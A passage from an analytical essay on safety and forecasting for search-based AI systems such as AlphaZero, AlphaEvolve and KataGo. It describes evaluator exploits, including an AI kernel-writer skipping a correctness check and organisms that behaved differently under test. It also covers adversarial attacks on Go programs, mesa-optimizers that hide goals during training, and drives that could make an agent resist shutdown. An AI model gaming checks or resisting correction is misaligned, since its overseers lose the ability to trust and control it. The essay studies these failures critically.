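The robot goes around the table. It doesn't need to have been trained on kitchens with children in them, as long as its model predicts the danger and its guardrail detects it. LeCun describes such systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". When the outcome is uncertain, the agent can plan for the worst case instead of the average one.

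LeCun contrasts this with language models, which he considers impossible to control. He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 correct some of their mistakes, so the formula doesn't describe them well.

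LeCun still defends the design. His slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University present it as a long-term vision, and LeCun (2026) also says that the agents at AMI Labs, the company he chairs, plan with a world model. According to Brown University (2026), he told the audience that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

The kitchen robot is safe only if its learned parts work. If the world model doesn't predict that the child will step forward, the direct route has a guardrail cost of 0 and a total cost of 2, so the robot takes it. Ivan Vendrov, in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, compares the remaining work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers can understand and debug each component separately but need a lot of testing to learn how the components interact in different environments.

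### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the problem is harder than that. His essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out the architecture. In that architecture, a fixed module called the Intrinsic Cost computes the agent's "discomfort". LeCun suggests the module might include hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, and pleasure at the joy of people nearby.

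The first of Byrnes's two objections is that some of these drives would work against human control. An agent that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Deleting hunger and pain from the list wouldn't be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. The agent may also need curiosity to learn at all.

The second is that nobody knows how to write kindness as code. LeCun's paper gives no code for it, so Byrnes imagines an obvious approach in which people rate video frames for whether the humans in them look happy, and a network learns to predict the ratings. Engineers then freeze this network and put it inside the cost module. The most important term in the objective is now a learned model, even though the objective looks like fixed code. An agent searching for high ratings might find odd video textures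 that raise the score more than real happiness does.

A similar problem affects the critic, a second learned part that estimates future costs. A powerful agent will consider plans unlike anything in its training, and its search will pick out those that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. Byrnes says that finding a good cost function is an open problem, without claiming that it is impossible, and that researchers should solve it before they build the rest of the agent.

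LeCun's 2022 paper also makes the Intrinsic Cost immutable, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. This would stop the agent from rewriting its own guardrails, but it would also make the objective harder for people to replace. Even if engineers did replace it, the critic would have learned to predict the old costs, just as AlphaZero's value network has learned the old rules.

### When search finds the flaw

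Evolutionary algorithms provided many examples of exploited objectives long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers in the field. In one, an algorithm was supposed to repair a program that sorted lists. The evaluator checked only whether the output was in order, so the algorithm evolved a program that always returned an empty list. In another, simulated creatures meant to evolve fast movement evolved to be very tall and fall over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

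A third anecdote is more worrying because it concerns a safety check. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his program tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs, but still reproduced quickly elsewhere. Selection alone produced this behaviour, without any intention to deceive. Having readable code for the objective and the search didn't prevent any of these results.

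Search systems that use a language model have also exploited flaws in their evaluators. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes kernels for Nvidia's chips, and claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of standard code. Outside users soon found that one of the kernels was about three times slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. AlphaEvolve exploited some of its evaluators in much the same way.

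More search doesn't always make this worse. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a true quality about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and its score exaggerates that quality by the same amount. With a million candidates, both figures rise to about 3.4, so the chosen candidate is better even though its score is more misleading.

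Rare loopholes are more dangerous. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a perfect score, a search of 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding the bug, while a search of a million will almost certainly find it. A system can therefore pass every small test and fail when its operators give it more computation.

Reinforcement learning also finds loopholes in rewards, but the damage is easier to repair in an explicit search system. When Sakana's evaluator failed, the company could fix the code and run the search again. A learned agent that has been rewarded for cheating has to be retrained, because correcting the reward doesn't remove the behavior from its weights.

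### AssistanceZero and hidden objectives

Alternatively, the objective can be left unstated, and the agent can infer it from a person's behaviour. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has a reason to watch for corrections because they give it information about the goal. It also gains nothing by merely appearing helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward that appearance, because it makes highly rated answers more likely even when they fooled the people rating them.

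In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a simplified version of Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero's network with two more outputs. One predicts which block belongs at each location, and the other predicts what the player will do next. Tree search needs both predictions because the assistant has no access to the reward or the next state. The researchers compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without search. A model trained to imitate people took the player's role.

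| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory of earlier steps | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero with search switched off after training | 158 | 27.3% |

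PPO mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, its guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points, so the safest choice was to build little. AssistanceZero learned to predict the house separately from learning what to do. This probably explains part of its advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

AssistanceZero also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

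In the last row of the table, which matters most for the safety argument, switching off the search after training made no difference. The finished assistant can therefore run as an end-to-end learned agent. Any safety it gains from being uncertain about the goal comes from the game it trained on, so it would keep that benefit without a programmed search. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure deception and had no full RLHF system to compare the assistant with.

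Their experiment also includes a small example of a badly stated objective. Rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own actions slightly raised the share of the house it built. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might benefit from stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

### How weak players beat KataGo

In Go, the objective is exact and has no loopholes to exploit, so any remaining weakness must come from the learned network or the search. After Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick, they trained a new opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won over 99% of its games against KataGo without search and over 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of its games.

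The new opponent loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the stones can no longer be saved. Human experts learned to use this method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each defence worked well against the original attacker, except that the transformer in the last row, which was not specifically trained against it, still lost 2.5% of its games. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

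| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move in all these games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and a person who understood one could easily defend against the others. Tseng and colleagues conclude that any particular attack is easy to stop, but that none of the three methods stops new attacks.

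Programmed search made these programs somewhat more robust than their networks alone. KataGo lost less often with search than without it. One of the new attackers won 81% of its games against a defended program that searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Search still couldn't make up for a value network that badly misjudged a whole class of positions.

Search can also make such errors harder to notice. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every possible position. The program played perfectly, so playing against it would not have revealed that its network sometimes chose a winning move while confidently predicting a loss. The largest errors were in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

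These results matter for plans to have one AI system supervise another. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* argues that if the helper system rating the main system's work has weaknesses like KataGo's, training will push the main system to exploit the helper instead of doing the task. A commenter on the article doubts that this is serious and expects it mainly to make training less efficient. How serious it is probably depends on how hard the main system optimises and whether people check its work independently.

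### Christiano's analogy with AlphaGo Zero

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a possible model for building safe AI. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he compares tree search to what he calls amplification, which makes a weak system stronger by using it many times. The search improves on the network's quick judgements, and distillation trains the network to reproduce these improved judgements.

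Christiano proposes to do the same with a system that people trust. It might start by imitating a person who answers simple questions. For a harder question, many copies of the system would divide up the work and combine their answers. Developers would then train a faster system to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the faster system. If the first system is trustworthy and neither step makes it less so, the final one should be trustworthy and far more capable.

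But the loop may amplify errors along with abilities. If each round had a 2% chance of introducing a lasting fault, the chance of completing 50 rounds without one would be about 36%. A fault could also make later ones more likely, since each system helps to train the next.

In AlphaGo Zero, the results of finished games correct the value network if its estimates drift. Christiano's scheme lacks this protection, because no rule determines whether an answer about economic policy is honest and wise. But KataGo's blind spot persisted through a very similar loop, even with exact results to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake. Copies of a trusted system that check each other's work could have the same problem.

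### Objectives inside the network

When engineers write a search algorithm, the objective they give it governs only that search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if training produces a network that runs its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective might match the training objective on examples like those seen in training but differ from it elsewhere. In the worst case, the network would behave well during training because doing so helped it pursue a different goal later.

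Researchers have found planning inside the Sokoban agent, which makes an internal search more plausible, although they found no sign of a hidden goal. If a network with an internal search and a hidden goal supplied the proposals in a search system, that goal would influence the result along with the written objective. This matters little in AlphaZero, whose network can only suggest legal moves and estimate who will win, but more in AlphaEvolve, where a general language model writes code that a computer then runs.

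End-to-end agents have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that writing the search by hand could make training less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, since the network would gain less from searching by itself. They leave open whether hand-written search can be good enough for general reasoning. If it can't, developers will want networks that do more of the reasoning internally, and this advantage will shrink.

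### Is it the architecture or the narrow field of action?

Learned agents appear to have a much worse record than AlphaZero or AlphaProof. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI has also reported that its models' written reasoning is becoming less readable, which makes such agents harder to supervise.

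However, these agents could run programs and use computer networks, while AlphaZero can only choose a move. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained has no programmed search, and it is just as harmless as AlphaZero. A fair test would compare two agents with the same language model, tools and permissions, only one of which has a programmed search, and count how often each did something its operators had forbidden. Without such a test, the good record of search systems is weak evidence that their architecture makes them safer.

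AlphaEvolve's exploits had small consequences because it could only write programs for a test, and people examined the results. The same kind of search with access to a company's servers might have done serious damage by exploiting a loophole.

Search is also safest when it can try bad ideas without carrying them out. AlphaZero can consider losing its queen thousands of times before it moves a piece, and AlphaProof can abandon a failed step and return to an earlier one. An agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't always undo it. To search safely among such actions, the agent would have to predict their effects with a learned model, and its safety would depend on that model being accurate in new situations.

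## What do these systems imply for forecasts of general agents?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Since 2008, they had been debating whether a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was possible. Hanson, an economist, expected slower progress, with many companies contributing.

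### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero didn't fit Hanson's view of AI progress. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson believed that AI would need a large stock of knowledge about each domain, plus specialised components that companies build and sell to one another, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program got stronger. One laboratory had built it from a few general parts. Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky reasoned that if gains this fast don't even require self-improvement, foom becomes easier to believe.

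Yudkowsky expected people to reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He said that anyone who relies on this reply must assume that the real world contains important facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson answered that the debate was about how fast one system's abilities could grow, relative to everyone else's, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Together, these tools were still far from human-level AI. Most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. So one strong program's reliance on mainly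 one simple tool is little evidence of what a broad system would need. Hanson added that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

Hanson's logic is sound, because evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view, and Hanson had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. But his estimate of centuries looks far less plausible now that one language model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

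*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, compares the two men's predictions with what had happened by then and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms: a desktop computer from 2008 might be enough for a human-level mind | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson was right |
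| Can AI projects easily use each other's improvements? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson was right |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than Hanson thinks | Yes | Unclear |

AlphaGo Zero is evidence for Yudkowsky's view on the last question. But the most general systems, language models, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky has replied that language models support his view too, because a single fairly simple network turned out to work across many domains. The 2023 review found no clear prediction of this in the original debate.

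AlphaGo Zero also used more computing power than Yudkowsky suggests in his post. The four chips he mentions ran the finished program, whereas training required millions of games of self-play. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that a system can learn a task without human knowledge of it if it can practise easily under exact rules, but very little evidence about how soon one system would be able to do most tasks.

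### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked for a nearer event they disagreed about, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem.

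Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in capability, from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would earn some credit as a forecaster, because he had given the event twice the probability. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned much less credit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. He warned against making too much of either result, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

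He gave a silver or bronze medal about a 20% chance, and that result would not have changed his mind at all. By the rule he had set in advance, the silver-medal score of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024 was not a reason to expect general agents sooner.

The gold medal result came a year later. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the company's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in natural language. A prediction market on the forecast rose to 93% and resolved as "yes" in December 2025, with Christiano's confirmation.

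The permitted methods made little difference to this outcome. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had explained what he would accept:

- The AI could write formal proofs or proofs in natural language.
- People could translate the problems into a formal language, as long as the translation didn't make them easier.
- The AI could generate many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit.
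- It had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours.
- Only complete solutions counted.

Tree search and Lean were both allowed, so AlphaProof's design would not have disqualified it in 2024. It missed because it was too slow and the combined score was one point short of gold. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the company Harmonic solved the same five problems as Google and OpenAI with a system that writes formal proofs. The rule on public release could have mattered more than a system's design. The IMO Grand Challenge, the contest on which Christiano based his forecast, required developers to release their system before the Olympiad, and neither Google nor OpenAI had done so.

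The methods matter more for interpreting the gold medal. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win in a year with convenient problems, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. He was right about the second point. The hardest problems by his rule were Problem 3 in 2024 and Problem 6 in 2025, both in combinatorics, and the medal-winning systems solved neither.

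Luck also played a part in the 2025 gold medals. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the 2025 systems solved were rated 25 or less, while the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems at or below 25. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Earlier models had also come close to this level, so Epoch AI sees the gold medals as a gain in reliability rather than a new ability.

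Christiano's planned update towards a hard takeoff looks too large. He had reasoned that a gold medal would mean progress depends on bursts of engineering effort rather than on steady scaling, but the winning models were a modest step beyond their predecessors. There is a stronger case for expecting powerful AI sooner, since Christiano said that public progress in AI mathematics over those four years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

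### Will learning from experience carry over to open domains?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They argue that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that learns from experience produces better data as it improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with Lean.

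"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that agents like AlphaZero did not progress from simulations with a single exact reward to open problems with many vague ones. It proposes "grounded rewards", which measure the consequences of an action instead of relying on an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a cook can judge a cake recipe by asking people whether they enjoyed the cake. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would show whether it had combined them well. The agent would also learn a world model, so that it could predict how its advice would affect the user's sleep before giving it.

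No part of this seems impossible, but there is little evidence that it will work outside closed domains. Silver and Sutton's two recent examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model, both learned mathematics from answers that a program could check. Results in the real world arrive much more slowly. If a fitness assistant got one useful result per user per month, a million users would give it 12 million results a year, whereas AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days. Those games also all followed the same rules, while people's health changes for many reasons unrelated to the advice they get.

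Grounded rewards can also be poor measures of what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for a language tutor, but a tutor trained only to maximize them might teach exam technique instead of the language. User feedback could correct this, but a student who is passing every exam may not notice the problem.

Silver left DeepMind to pursue this approach at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Four of the six "cofounders" who joined later had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so even Silver's own game systems sometimes needed human data when the game was complicated enough.

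The money shows that investors take the idea seriously, but not that it works. Better evidence would be an agent that kept improving for months at a real job, with no simulator or automatic checker, and ended up performing much better than a language model that only kept notes. This comparison is important because Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include an agent that adapts through its context without changing its weights. On that definition, some language-model agents already learn from experience, which makes it hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong.

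### Will progress stay fastest where checking is cheap?

Training by trial and error needs a reward, and search needs a way to choose among candidates. In mathematics and much of programming, a program can easily supply both. This suggests that AI will keep improving fastest in those fields, and that forecasters should not assume the same pace in management, medicine or social science.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their results can be verified, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to check it. He also thinks that today's systems cannot come up with a good question or theory. Even so, he gave about a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

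The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then tests how often a model completes each one. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It does not mean that the model can reliably do tasks of this length. If β were 0.86, the model would complete 80% of tasks only when they took a person about a fifth as long as h.

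In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A working month is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings from 16 hours. If we count from March 2026, when METR tested the model, the horizon would reach a month in early 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%, so both the starting point and the rate of this extrapolation are uncertain.

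The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for general forecasts. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and most are scored automatically, so the horizon mostly measures progress where answers are easy to check. It can't show whether progress is slower elsewhere. Few people have built benchmarks that need an expert to judge every answer, because they are expensive to build.

A small study of AI research does find a gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents could run their code to see whether it worked, but they had no such test of whether they had answered the research question well. We would expect this result from the argument, though there were only two cases.

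The 2025 Olympiad suggests that progress may not depend on automatic checking. Google's and OpenAI's models wrote proofs that no program could check, had one chance to submit them, and left no logical gaps in the five they completed. Epoch AI considers this the most interesting part of the result, because it may show that a model can learn a standard that people recognise easily but can't write as code. However, mathematicians agree unusually well about what makes a proof valid. If models learned to apply the looser standards of good strategy or good history just as reliably, knowing which work a program can easily check would no longer help much in predicting where progress comes next.

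### Could general ability arrive as many separate services?

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questions the assumption that advanced AI will be a general agent. He expects developers to automate one task after another, including those involved in developing AI. Each system would provide a service, such as designing a circuit or translating a contract, and then stop. Together the services could do everything a general agent could, including creating new services as needed. AI research could then speed up enormously without any one system having lasting goals of its own.

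AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve fit this description well, since both produce a separate specialist for each task. AlphaEvolve's speedup of Gemini's training was a small example of AI improving AI without a general agent. The 2024 Olympiad entry, which combined AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 and Gemini, was also a collection of services.

A year later, a single general model did better than the whole collection. This counts against the idea that general ability has to come from many specialists, but that idea was closer to Hanson's view than to Drexler's. Drexler's claim is mainly about how people will use AI, so a general model that handles one limited task at a time still counts as a service. Customers seem to want agents, which is a harder problem for his forecast. OpenAI and its competitors sell systems that work for hours with access to a user's files and accounts, because handing over a whole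 job is more convenient than dividing it into services.

Most forecasts are about when one system will be able to do nearly everything a person can. If Drexler's argument is right, AI services could automate most research and office work long before such a system exists, so a forecast meant to capture the economic effects should predict them directly.

### Do language-model agents make the game systems irrelevant?

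General agents, as far as they exist, came from networks trained to predict human text, not from AlphaZero, and they acquired their range from that text. Silver and Sutton accept this and say researchers largely gave up on learning from experience because language models could do so much more. Even people who followed AI mathematics closely expected Olympiad gold to take more than a language model. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* predicted that the winner would not be "just an LLM" and pointed to AlphaProof. OpenAI says it won gold without a narrow method designed for the task.

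AlphaZero is therefore weak evidence about how wide a range of tasks general agents will handle, for sceptics as well as optimists. Language-model agents may not need exact rules as AlphaZero did, and its mastery of three games doesn't imply that AI will soon master most jobs.

The game systems show how far trial and error can go with a reliable reward. They surpassed the best human players without copying them, and kept improving. Language-model developers now use the same principle. The success of DeepSeek's R1 makes AlphaZero more relevant to forecasts in mathematics and programming than it was when language models learned only from text.

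Programmed search hasn't disappeared either. For the 2025 problems, the MathArena project had each publicly available model it tested write 32 solutions and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI reports that this helped a great deal. It also mentions a professor's claim to have reached gold-medal level by building a program around the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without additional training. Nobody has independently verified the claim. If it is right, a fairly simple search improved results about as much as whatever Google did to produce its experimental model.

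### What the sceptics doubt in 2026

Most of the leading sceptics doubt language models rather than AI in general. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. LeCun said in September 2026 that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. In the same month, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, is a general intelligence.

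According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver thinks a general agent has to keep learning while it works, as does Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. The article also notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from language models.

These sceptics disagree about what is missing, and some are sceptical only if "current methods" is defined narrowly. Silver and Sutton, for example, are sceptical if it means language models trained on human text, but not if it includes reinforcement learning, world models and planning. They wrote in 2025 that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation for the agents they have in mind.

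### One forecast stated both ways

Suppose the event is that by the end of 2030, one trained system completes at least half of a new set of month-long projects from ten professions. Experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. A forecaster might divide the possibilities like this, with probabilities invented for the example:

| What happens by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
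| A language model succeeds by itself, in one attempt | 10% |
| A language model succeeds, but only with a programmed search that runs and compares many attempts | 25% |
| A system succeeds, but only with a method nobody has yet made to work, such as reliable lifelong learning | 15% |
| No system succeeds | 50% |

If "current methods" excludes programmed search, the forecaster gives them a 10% chance of success. If it includes programmed search, the chance is 35%.

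The difference is even larger for the question sceptics usually prefer, which is whether a general agent will require something new. Some system succeeds in the first three rows, which add up to 50%. Current methods are not enough in 40 of those 50 points (80%) under the narrow definition, and in 15 (30%) under the broad one. The same person could therefore honestly answer "probably" or "probably not", depending on the definition.

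The definition also determines which new results would change a forecast. If a new model could do in one attempt what earlier models needed 100 attempts to do, the forecaster might move ten points from the second row to the first. The narrow forecast would double to 20%, while the broad one would stay at 35%. If experiments showed that repeated attempts hardly help on work that no program can check, the second row might fall by ten points, which would lower only the broad forecast, to 25%.

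A model that tries several approaches within one long answer belongs in the first row, because no outside program directs it. A system that picks the most common of 64 answers belongs in the second row, even though the program that does the picking is only a few lines long. Christiano's Olympiad rules handled such borderline cases well. They allowed a company to divide its computing power among 100 approaches if an automatic rule chose the final answer, but did not allow it to make 100 full-length attempts and report the best one.
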